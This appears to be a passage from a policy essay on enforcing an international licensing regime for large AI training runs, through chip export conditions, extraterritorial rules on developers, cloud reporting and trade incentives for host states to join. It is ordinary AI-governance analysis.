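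Cloud companies with Chinese customers are the most exposed to the controls. Greg Poling of CSIS summarized Washington's message to the region as "you can't have Chinese customers, period" in his interview with Okun and Viterale, *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects new projects to take months longer. He said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that lenders will wait until they know when the chips will arrive. Companies that rent from American cloud providers will be less affected.

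The other three countries are less prepared to control chip exports themselves. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher in Singapore, told CNA that Thailand has not fully implemented its export control framework and that Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade laws. A trader could therefore re-export chips from Indonesia without clear legal consequences. Fedasiuk, who says he does not follow Brazil closely, calls it the outlier among the five. He suggests that US officials are worried about Brazil's large computing industry and its looser rules on disclosing who runs a company.

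### The Megaspeed affair

Enforcement had been failing for some time before the new rule. American authorities suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was one of Nvidia's partners in the region, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the company says its business is lawful and that the American government's statement on the investigation announced no charges.

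The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In June, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation.

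The first public sanction came seventeen months after the inspection. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the *Entity List*, its blacklist of companies that need a license to receive American goods. Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). One of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to a Megaspeed subsidiary. Alibaba denies ever diverting chips and plans to contest the listing.

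The delay was not entirely harmless, even though Nvidia had stopped its own sales. Nvidia's decision did not bind other suppliers and could not recover chips Megaspeed already had. Seventeen months was also long enough for a cluster of 750 H100s to complete 13 training runs of 10^24 FLOP, one after another.

Before Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed, the treasury secretary complained publicly that the company was still not on the list, and Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of ignoring repeated warnings. The Treasury and the National Security Council, not Commerce, wrote the new export rule.

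Several other organizations had some of the evidence. HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches* reports that Singapore's police and customs service began their own inquiry in February 2025. It says the police found too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over suspected false declarations about servers, and that other inquiries continue. It also reports that Indonesian police found empty server racks at a Megaspeed subsidiary. Sales records could show that servers went to a buyer, but somebody had to visit the building to check that they were still there.

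Chris McGuire, a former export controls official, thought the eventual listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, because Commerce had left out a designation that applies a stronger version of the foreign direct product rule to companies on the Entity List. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees about the most powerful chips, because the worldwide rule already covers them and BIS presumes that it will refuse licenses for listed companies. The gap may remain for weaker chips.

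Under the American export control system, officials could seriously suspect a company for months while it remained formally free to buy from anyone. A licensing agreement would need much faster decisions. Its authority could, for instance, suspend deliveries to a datacenter as soon as inspectors found chips missing, and determine fault later.

### Three orders that test the rule

The November rule and the MIRI draft both count chips, but for different purposes.

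| | November 2026 rule | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Size that triggers it | Access above 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s | A cluster larger than 16 H100s |
| Deciding fact | Where the customer or buyer has its headquarters | Where the chips are and what they train |
| Who must act | The supplier, or the datacenter if its customers change | The member state and the datacenter operator |
| Information collected | Owners, customers, products and quantities | Chip register, training code and training data |

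The first row alone leaves a large gap. A Chinese company could rent 740 H100s in the Chilean datacenter without triggering the worldwide control and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 40 days. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the gap would hardly matter, because the same chips would need more than ten years to reach it.

Suppose an American developer orders 5,000 B200s for its own datacenter in Johor, Malaysia, and rents none of its computing capacity to Chinese companies. Malaysia is one of the five listed countries, but because the buyer is headquartered in the United States, the supplier needs no license and only has to file monthly reports. The developer could pass 10^24 FLOP in less than three days without anyone's approval. If the United States had joined a licensing agreement and Malaysia had not, the agreement would need to control sites like this one, but the exemption would let the supplier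 ship the chips.

A Brazilian company wants 1,000 H100s to run finished models for customers in São Paulo. Although it plans no training, its supplier needs an export license and may wait months for one. If BIS approves the order, the company can then start training anyway and pass 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Unless BIS had written some other condition into the license, it would have a reason to object only if the customer were Chinese. The rule therefore obstructs a purchase that the agreement would allow, without restricting the training that the agreement forbids.

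**A European developer's run in a friendly state.** A European developer cannot get approval at home for a large training run, so it rents 2,000 H100s for two weeks in a friendly country that has not joined the agreement, such as Norway (though Norway would probably join). The datacenter's owner bought the chips years earlier and has no Chinese customers. The chips stay where they are, and the customer check shows an ordinary European company. The supplier needs no license and nobody files a report, so American officials might never learn of the run. The export rule could apply only if the developer were training the model for a Chinese company or planned to provide it to one.

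Tightening the rule against China would not help with any of these orders. The rule would need a different test.

### Making a facility license a condition of export

Exporting members could require suppliers to show that large orders are going to licensed datacenters. The Brazilian order would then proceed as follows:

1. The company applies to the agreement's authority for a facility license. Brazil has not joined, so the company accepts inspections by contract.
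2. The supplier applies for an export license, naming the datacenter and listing the chips' serial numbers.
3. The exporting government confirms the facility license with the authority and approves the shipment.
4. Inspectors check the serial numbers when the chips arrive and again at intervals.
5. The export license forbids the company to start a run above the agreement's threshold without run approval, or to move the chips to an unlicensed site.
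6. If the company breaks these terms, exporting members stop its supply of chips, parts and technical support.

Most of the legal tools already exist. The foreign direct product rule would cover Nvidia chips from Taiwan. The November rule's provisions on later changes of use could also apply to training, so starting an unapproved run would require permission, as taking on a new Chinese customer does now. If a datacenter's operator refused to answer questions, suppliers would have to assume the datacenter had no license.

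The United States has also put detailed conditions on individual chip exports. Under the January 2026 policy on sales to China, the buyer must check its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity of the same product sold for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register. An export license can therefore regulate what happens after delivery, but whether the buyer complies depends on inspection.

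A contract between the Brazilian company and the authority would not guarantee inspections, because Brazil's government could refuse visas to the inspectors or order the company to keep them out. Singapore let foreign agents into Megaspeed, which is encouraging, but that was a single company suspected of smuggling. Regular inspections of every large datacenter would be a much bigger concession, and a government that had declined to join the agreement might not make it.

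The size limit would determine how much paperwork this creates. Sixteen H100s have about 253,000 TPP, 1/47 of the November threshold, so under the MIRI draft universities and small companies would need facility licenses too. Buyers could still order one eight-chip server at a time, so exporting members would have to share sales records to notice when one buyer accumulated dozens. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, members could ignore these buyers and concentrate on orders of several thousand chips.

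Chips already abroad are harder to control, because exporters sold most of them without requiring a facility license. The exporting members could announce that these chips now need one too, as BIS did when it gave existing datacenters 90 days to get permission for their Chinese customers. Owners would have a reason to apply if they needed more chips, but not if they needed only one training run.

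### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

One bill in Congress would tie chip exports to other countries' AI rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. It would stop the construction and expansion of American datacenters until Congress passes laws on AI's effects on safety, workers and the environment. It would also ban exports of AI chips and other computing hardware to any country without such protections, including China, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

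The bill bars exports to states without similar rules, but its test applies to a country's laws, not to individual datacenters. The Brazilian company could not qualify by accepting inspectors if Brazil lacked the required laws. A country with strict controls on training might also fail because its labor or environmental protections fell short. If Brazil did pass the required laws, the test would not require anyone to check what a particular datacenter trained.

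The export ban would at least stop the moratorium on American construction from pushing new datacenters into countries with no rules. Without the ban, developers would have a strong reason to install their chips there.

The bill has little chance of becoming law in this form. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged in March that neither house was likely to advance it, and most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium. The November elections changed the balance in Congress, but unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

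### Which supplier states must agree

On its own, the United States could legally impose the facility-license condition on Nvidia's chips. But the arrangement would then depend on one government's policy, and the Diffusion Rule lasted only four months before the US government stopped supporting it. If Taiwan put the same condition into its own export law, its customs officers could stop an unlicensed shipment even if the United States dropped the condition. Taiwan is the most valuable second supplier because TSMC makes the chips and knows how many it has made.

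The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea matter more over several years. Another country needs ASML's Dutch machines and Japanese production equipment to build advanced chip factories, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that training chips need. If these states kept selling freely to non-members, a second supply chain could grow outside the agreement. The three states could do little about a training run that starts next month, because the chips for it already exist.

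Chips invoiced to a buyer in Singapore or another trading center may go somewhere else, as Wong's figures show, so the condition has to apply to the building where the chips will run. Trading states could help by giving exporting members the final address of each shipment.

China's participation matters most if the training limit is low. Even during a shortage, Huawei could spare enough chips for a run just above 10^24 FLOP. If China stayed out of the agreement, a haven could rent or buy those chips without an American license. Huawei would struggle to supply runs of 10^26 FLOP, so a limit at that level would be easier to enforce without China for a few years.

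### Controls aimed at China in an agreement that needs China

If China joined the agreement, it would be helping to enforce it while remaining a target of the current controls. Even if a Chinese developer had run approval to train in a licensed datacenter in Malaysia, the November rule would still require the datacenter's supplier to get an American export license because the customer is Chinese. Beijing could fairly ask why its companies should accept inspections and limits if Washington still treats them as a threat when they comply.

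China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to International Business Times UK. Fedasiuk had argued that Beijing should not retaliate, since it says its developers do not depend on foreign computing power. But Okun and Viterale point out that China could use its law against foreign sanctions. In May 2025 its commerce ministry warned that companies applying American restrictions on Huawei chips might violate that law. A datacenter that asked a Chinese customer about its owners, as American rules require, could face a similar conflict between the two countries' laws. Any facility license would include the same customer checks, so the agreement would need Beijing to tell its companies to answer.

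Washington has reasons to keep some controls even if China joins. AI chips have military uses that a limit on training does not address, and the agreement might collapse after China had imported a large stock. Letting Chinese customers rent chips abroad would be a safer concession than shipping chips to China. The United States could automatically allow these customers to use licensed datacenters outside China for training runs approved under the agreement. If China withdrew, the datacenters could disconnect them the same day, whereas chips already in China would stay there.

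Smuggled chips would be harder to negotiate over. A facility register would have to include the large stock of smuggled chips that Epoch AI estimates China has. But Beijing insists that no smuggling takes place, as Fedasiuk notes, and any owner who declared such chips would give American prosecutors evidence. The United States could offer not to punish owners for chips they declare by a fixed date. That would reward some of the people its export controls were meant to stop, but without it many of the chips would probably stay off the register.

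## Reaching the companies that train abroad

Export conditions do little about chips that are already in a non-member state. But the company that trains on them, or the one that runs the datacenter, may come from a member state, and governments have long regulated what their companies and citizens do abroad. A member could use this power, called *extraterritorial jurisdiction*, to require run approval wherever its companies train.

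### Legal grounds and their limits

Under international law, a state may make rules about conduct abroad if it has a recognized connection to that conduct. But it needs the other country's consent to send inspectors or police there to enforce them.

Nationality is the firmest legal basis for a state to regulate what a company does abroad. In 1932 the US Supreme Court upheld fines against Harry Blackmer, an American living in France who had ignored orders to come home and testify. The government collected the fines from property he still had in the United States. A member could enforce run approval in the same way, by acting against a developer's assets and managers at home.

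A state can also regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects on its territory. In 1945 an American appeals court applied antitrust law to foreign aluminum producers that had agreed abroad to restrict output, because the agreement was meant to affect American imports and did so. Members might argue that their rules should cover foreign developers too, because a dangerous model threatens their people wherever it is trained. But the argument is weaker before any harm has occurred, and run approval has to happen before training starts.

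A developer can also agree by contract to submit its training runs for approval, in return for chips, computing time or investment. About 170 states have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which obliges their courts to recognize foreign arbitration awards. A contract may therefore be enforceable in a host state whose courts would ignore a member's regulations. But it binds only the companies that signed it, and arbitrators usually award damages long after a run has finished.

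Subsidiaries are the hardest case, because a company formed under the host state's law is arguably that state's national. In 1982 the United States barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, cited the ban in refusing to deliver seismic equipment that a French customer was buying for the Soviet Union. A court in The Hague ordered it to deliver, reasoning that a company formed under Dutch law was Dutch. The United States lifted the ban later that year.

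Members would also have to state in their own statutes that the rule applies abroad. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. In 1991 the Supreme Court decided on that basis that a ban on job discrimination did not protect an American working for an American company in Saudi Arabia. Within months, Congress amended the law to cover Americans who work abroad for American companies or for foreign companies controlled by American ones, except where compliance would break the host country's law. A licensing agreement could copy the control test but not the exception, because a compute haven could use it to exempt every developer on its territory by making it illegal to seek run approval.

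Treaties have required this kind of legislation before. Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must extend its criminal law to prohibited acts that its citizens commit anywhere in the world. That duty covers only individuals, so a licensing agreement would have to extend it to companies and the subsidiaries they control.

### Who operates datacenters outside the United States

A foreign developer may train in a datacenter run by a domestic company. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, call such an operator a potential *jurisdictional hook*, a legal basis for a government to claim authority over something otherwise outside its reach. They built a registry of 775 datacenter projects in 123 countries to estimate how many have such a hook.

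The researchers searched 193 countries, leaving out the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", and followed up by hand where the answer was unclear. They recorded 26 variables per project, including its owner, cost, operator and any delays, from news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They copied nothing directly from the AI's summaries. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. A company counted as an operator if it ran the datacenter or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

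Few projects disclose how many chips they hold, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. The registry covers $360 billion of existing and planned investment. An appendix to the earlier version, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), breaks it down by the operator's nationality:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
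|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, in countries other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate less than a fifth of the projects, but these account for almost half of the investment because they are more expensive. Richardson and colleagues add the capacity inside the United States, which the market research firm Synergy puts at 54% of the world's total. The American government could therefore have a claim on about 76% of the world's computing capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48), or 80% if only AI datacenters are counted.

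These estimates are very uncertain. If every unidentified operator were American, the American share of foreign investment would be 84% instead of 48%. The researchers also warn that missing data on China may make their worldwide figure too high. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, which suggests that the overall picture is about right, although this figure measures who owns the chips rather than who operates the buildings.

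A more basic limitation for a licensing agreement is that the registry covers all countries except the United States, including many that would probably join. An American operator in Germany adds little if Germany is a member, because German inspectors can visit the site. Members need to know the American share in the countries that stay out, which depends on who joins. Adding China would extend their reach only slightly, since Chinese companies operating outside China account for about 1% of the investment. The study does not give separate figures for operators from other likely members, such as France or Japan, but all foreign operators that are neither American nor Chinese together account for almost none of the investment.

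American companies were the only identified operators, by investment, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight. In India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, among others, the researchers found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

Several features of the registry could distort these shares:

- The search question mentioned "partnerships with large companies", which may have turned up more projects with well-known foreign partners than a neutral question would have.
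- Many projects had no published cost, so they count for nothing in the investment shares.
- Some of the datacenters will never open. Researchers found reports of serious setbacks for 12% of the projects, and for 30% of those in Malaysia.
- Most of the Gulf's chip deals came after the search ended.

Operators also differ in how much they control. The study's list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to customers that bring their own servers. A company like this could cut off the electricity but would know little about a training run. A cloud company that owns the chips can see who is using them and for how long. Richardson and colleagues stress that a claim to authority is not enough by itself, because control also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

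A developer that wants to avoid oversight will look for operators over which members have no leverage. Domestic operators account for 11% of the registry's investment, or about $40 billion. A thousand H100s cost $25 million, so if the limit on training is low, members cannot rely on operators alone and must also reach the developer.

### Run approval that follows the developer

The simplest rule would forbid any company from a member state, or controlled by one, from starting a run above the threshold without approval, wherever the chips are. The European developer in the earlier example, which rents 2,000 H100s for two weeks in a friendly non-member, would use about 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilization. That is just under the MIRI draft's prohibition and far above the level at which a developer needs written approval. A rule that applies to the developer would cover this run, while the American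 export rule probably would not.

Much of the approval process could take place in Europe. The developer's staff would show inspectors the training code and data at the developer's offices there, where inspectors need no permission from the host country, and would send saved copies of the unfinished model back to Europe. Inspectors could not confirm from Europe that the datacenter was running the approved code unless its operator admitted them or sent them reliable logs. The authority could refuse to approve sites whose operators did neither.

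Detecting a run that the developer never reports is harder. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the two-week rental would cost about $1.7 million, a payment that auditors and tax officials could find in the company's accounts. Employees would also know about the run, and members could protect and reward those who report it. A fine based on the rental bill would be too small to deter developers. If a model is worth $500 million to its developer and the chance of discovery is 30%, the fine would have to exceed $1.67 billion to remove the expected gain. Few young companies could pay that, so the managers who order a run would need to face personal penalties.

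### What cloud providers can report

Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they already have the figures to estimate how large a customer's training run could have been. An H100 at 40% utilization does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

| Threshold | H100-hours needed | Rental cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7,000 | $17,500 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 | $1.75 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $175 million |

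Members could require their providers to verify each large customer's identity, record who owns it, and report any customer whose use passes one of these levels. A reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover a handful of companies, while 10^22 would cover thousands of universities and small firms. Efficient customers need fewer hours, so the reporting threshold should be well below the figures in the table.

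A high total would give officials a reason to ask whether anyone had trained a model, but would not prove that they had, because serving a popular model also takes many chip-hours. A customer could divide its use among several providers, so a single authority would have to add up the providers' reports under the customer's ultimate owner. Richardson and colleagues cite an earlier proposal, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024), under which providers would also verify what developers tell regulators and cut off any that break the rules.

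Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American cloud provider that receives a valid warrant must hand over a customer's data even if the data is in another country. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) gives the act as an example of why the physical location of a cloud may matter little to its customers. The act helps investigators who already have a suspect, but it does not require a provider to report large customers or stop their work.

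In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader duty for American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that malicious hackers could use. The reporting requirement rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider that reports voluntarily risks losing the customer to a competitor that does not, so a licensing agreement would need to make reporting compulsory.

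### The Remote Access Security Act

The United States has been trying to settle whether its export law covers rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the bureau also supported a bill to give it authority over such services. The bureau then issued its November rule on remote access without waiting for the bill.

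The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored a Senate version. Latham & Watkins (2026) described the House bill as awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee, and it had not become law by 18 November. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills, but not the Remote Access Security Act, to the annual defense act (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Unless Congress passes the bill before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, although the House vote suggests they would find support.

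The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access, as it can for exports. The bill defines remote access as a "foreign person" using a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the secretary of commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition is not limited to China. If the United States joined a licensing agreement, the secretary could determine that large unapproved training runs pose such a risk, and then require a Brazilian company to get a license to train on American chips in Chile.

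The same definition leaves out American developers, who are not foreign persons. A company in San Francisco could rent chips in Chile without falling under the bill, though a subsidiary formed under Chilean law might be covered. To cover American companies, Congress would need a separate statute based on their nationality. The bill would also be hard to enforce when the chips are Chinese, because the United States would have little leverage over the Chinese provider. The bill could still cover a foreign developer that rents Huawei's Ascend chips, since the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed in May 2025 guidance that several of them fall under American export law.

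### Investors and staff

Members can also restrict their citizens' investments in foreign developers. A US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bars Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that develop models using more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires them to notify the Treasury of certain investments in companies whose models use more than 10^23. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the ban starts at 10^24. American investors must also take reasonable steps to stop foreign companies they control from making forbidden investments. A licensing agreement could apply similar restrictions to any developer that trains without approval, regardless of its country.

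This would hurt a startup that hopes to build a $50 billion datacenter with outside investment. It would not stop a Gulf sovereign wealth fund from paying for one itself, and a run of 10^24 FLOP on rented chips costs so little that its developer may not need investors.

Limits on staff could have more effect, because relatively few people know how to run the largest training jobs. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker, promptly told its American employees to stop serving customers there. Members could likewise bar their citizens from working on unapproved training runs in any country.

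But many researchers at American companies are citizens of other countries, and a rule based on citizenship would not cover an Indian researcher who returned to India unless India had the same rule. Members also generally cannot stop researchers from leaving, because international human rights law protects the right to leave one's country, with limited exceptions. The staff rule would therefore work best if the main countries that train AI researchers, including China and India, had joined the agreement.

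### Trump's threat to tax datacenters abroad

On 20 November 2026 President Trump said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build datacenters in other countries. He gave no details and had not yet told his own officials, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). His one example was an unnamed company that wants to build in Finland. Google had announced a €13 billion investment there in September, according to Stan's *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (2026). Stan found no such policy in the White House's releases that day.

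The threatened tax has no evident legal basis. *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) reports that Congress has the power to impose federal taxes, and that the president did not say whether he would ask Congress for the tax or rely on existing powers. Emergency powers look unpromising, because the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the main emergency economic law does not authorize tariffs. A president could more plausibly use that law to forbid certain foreign investments, as the Treasury's rule on China does.

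A tax on construction would also suit a licensing agreement badly. Trump wants to keep AI infrastructure in the United States and away from China, so his tax would penalize a datacenter in Finland, probably a member state, as much as one in a haven. A 10% tax on Google's Finnish investment would come to €1.3 billion, while a developer that rented chips for two weeks would pay nothing. Companies could respond by renting datacenters that foreign firms build and operate, and the American government would then lose its leverage over those sites. Richardson and colleagues recommend roughly the opposite, that Washington consider ways to keep American operators in strategically important places.

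A penalty would fit the agreement better if it covered both building and renting datacenters, but only those without a facility license. An American company could then still build in Finland, or in a non-member state that admitted inspectors.

### Companies that change nationality

An objection to any rule based on nationality is that a company can change its nationality. American companies have done so to save tax. In a *tax inversion*, a company places itself under a new parent in a country with lower taxes, and its managers often stay where they were. When the medical device maker Medtronic bought the Irish company Covidien in 2015, the new parent was legally Irish, but Medtronic kept its operational headquarters in Minnesota. Dozens of American companies had inverted by then.

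Congress had tried to stop the practice in 2004. Under its rule, the tax authorities treat the new parent as American if the old company's shareholders own at least 80% of it and the group does little business in the new country. Companies then looked for foreign partners large enough to bring their shareholders' stake below 80%. In April 2016 the Treasury tightened how it counts those shares, and two days later Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with Allergan that would have made it Irish. Inversions became rare after Congress cut the corporate tax rate in 2017, which suggests that the size of the tax saving mattered as well as the rules.

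The history partly supports the objection. Companies will change nationality on paper when that is profitable, and they will redesign their deals around a single numerical test. But the government was able to ignore a move made only on paper, and it stopped one of the largest deals ever planned by changing its rules. A licensing agreement could count a developer as a member's company if it meets any one of several tests: where it is incorporated, where its managers and researchers work, who controls it, and where it was based when negotiations began. A developer that reincorporated in Abu Dhabi but kept its researchers in California would remain covered.

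If a company is sold to a foreign owner, the buyer may move its staff and model weights abroad for good. Many governments already review foreign purchases of sensitive companies, and the United States can block them through a committee led by the Treasury. Member states could refuse sales to buyers from non-member states, or approve them only if the weights stay in a licensed datacenter. They would also have to treat a sale of the weights alone as an export.

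Neither measure would stop researchers from resigning and starting a new company in a haven with local money. Inverted companies seldom had to move their staff to get the tax saving, and few developers would want to move theirs under a scheme that approves most runs. Under a halt, however, developers that did move could gain a frontier model that nobody else is allowed to train.

### Clusters at sea and in orbit

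A ship could easily carry a thousand H100s, which need about 1.4 megawatts. On the high seas, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and other states may board it without that state's consent only in a few cases, such as piracy. If the flag state is a member, the cluster needs a facility license. Otherwise the ship is in effect a small compute haven, although the nationality rules still bind a developer or owner from a member state. Shipowners can switch flags quickly, so members would want the largest registries, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, to join. Other states may board a ship that flies no flag, and a coastal state is sovereign within 12 nautical miles of its coast.

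A similar rule applies to satellites. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and states must authorize and supervise what their companies do in space. Orbital clusters were tiny in November 2025, when the American company Starcloud launched a single H100. A thousand H100s need more than ten times the power that the International Space Station's original solar arrays supply, which is up to about 120 kilowatts. Few countries can launch large satellites, and those that do already license private launches, so any that belong to the agreement could refuse to launch a large cluster that has no facility license.

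## Persuading host states to join

Export conditions and nationality rules leave gaps that a host state could close, because its officials can enter any datacenter on its territory without asking another government. A host that joins the agreement has a duty to use that power. But the more states join, the more a host government gains by staying out.

### What the last state outside stands to gain

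Imagine ten identical states that could each host large training runs. The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are as follows:

- A state that joins loses 3 units: 2 from the training business it turns away and 1 from the cost of inspections.
- Half of the business it turns away never takes place anywhere. This makes all ten states safer, whether or not they have joined, and is worth 1 unit to each.
- The other half, worth 1 unit, moves to the states still outside, which share it equally.

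| Other states that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Advantage of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 9 | 7 | 18 | 11 |

If everyone joins, each state gets 7 units, and if nobody joins, each gets 0. But each state does better by staying out, whatever the others do. If nine states join, the tenth gets 9 units of safety from their membership and another 9 from hosting all the training that left them. Economists call a state in this position a *free rider* because it benefits from what others contribute without contributing itself.

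The example assumes that safety improves gradually as more states join, the way air gets cleaner as more states cut pollution. If a single training run in the last state outside the agreement could cause a worldwide catastrophe, that state would suffer too, and a government that believed this would have a strong reason to join without pressure. Free riding is therefore most likely among governments that doubt the danger or think someone else will take the same risk anyway.

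### How trade limits can reverse the incentive

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade sanctions against outsiders can make every state prefer to join once enough others have. Suppose each member refuses chips and market access to every state outside the agreement. With each refusal, the outsider loses 2 units and the member loses 1.

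| Other states that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | −2.6 |
| 4 | −3 | −3.3 |
| 8 | 5 | −4 |
| 9 | 7 | 0 |

A state prefers to join if at least four others are members, and otherwise prefers to stay out. The same ten states could therefore end up with full membership or no agreement, depending on how many others they expect to join.

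Until seven states have joined, each member is also worse off than it would be with no agreement, because it gives up trade with so many others. The founders could avoid this by agreeing that the trade limits take effect only when a seventh state joins. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

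A weak penalty can fail even when most states join. If an outsider lost 1 unit per refusal instead of 2, a ninth state would still join, but the tenth would get 9 units by staying out and only 7 by joining. The agreement would then have nine members, with the tenth state outside it as a compute haven. So the penalty must outweigh what the last host can earn when it has no competitors.

Outsiders must also believe that members will carry out the threat, even though doing so hurts members too. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible mainly because its parties feared that production would move to non-parties, which gave them their own reason to restrict trade. Members of a licensing agreement would have a similar reason to withhold chips from a haven. But chip companies would lose revenue and would probably lobby for exceptions.

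Outsiders may also retaliate. A Gulf state, for instance, could stop investing in members' AI companies. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, criticize an influential "climate club" proposal for assuming that outsiders will not retaliate. In their model, retaliation makes free riding more likely to remain the best choice despite the sanctions. Even where full membership is possible, retaliation makes joining the riskier option for each state.

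Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the idea in a laboratory, where groups voted on whether to tie trade to contributions to a shared benefit. In some groups, one vote was enough to impose the link on everyone. In others, the link took effect only if a majority at least as large as the tipping point voted for it. Groups that needed only one vote tried the link more often, but they also failed more often to get everyone to cooperate. Groups that needed the majority did better overall, especially when trade was worth relatively little. Governments may behave differently from laboratory players, but the result supports waiting for enough founding members before restricting trade.

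### Certifying whole states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose to build this pressure into a permanent system, modeled partly on aviation. The United Nations aviation agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. In the same way, an International AI Organization would certify *jurisdictions*, meaning states and their regulators, and each state would supervise its own companies. The system would work as follows:

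1. The organization sets minimum standards in cooperation with national regulators and companies.
2. A state that wants certification puts the standards into its own law.
3. The organization examines the law and the state's ability to enforce it, then decides whether to certify the state.
4. Certified states refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and refuse to export AI chips to those states.

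Each certified state would require three kinds of license. The first, similar to a run approval, would cover any model above a limit such as 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would have to describe the training data, procedure and hardware to the regulator before starting. The second, equivalent to a facility license, would cover datacenters above a size such as 1,000 chips, which would have to account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed customers. The third would cover AI companies that train large models and would depend on their security and past conduct.

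These limits are only examples, and they no longer fit together well. A datacenter with 990 H100s would need no license, but it could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

In the weaker version of the system, each certified state chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states. In the stronger version, a state must write both trade restrictions into its law before the organization will certify it. Governments usually have to decide to punish an outsider, and each would rather have others bear the cost. Under the stronger version, the punishment is automatic, and governments that want to spare an outsider must first agree to change the rules.

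This makes the agreement harder to abandon quietly but more vulnerable to the loss of a large market. If the United States left, the remaining states would have to restrict trade with it or lose their certification. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few such markets left, they could start a chain reaction that reduces the agreement to its weaker version or ends it.

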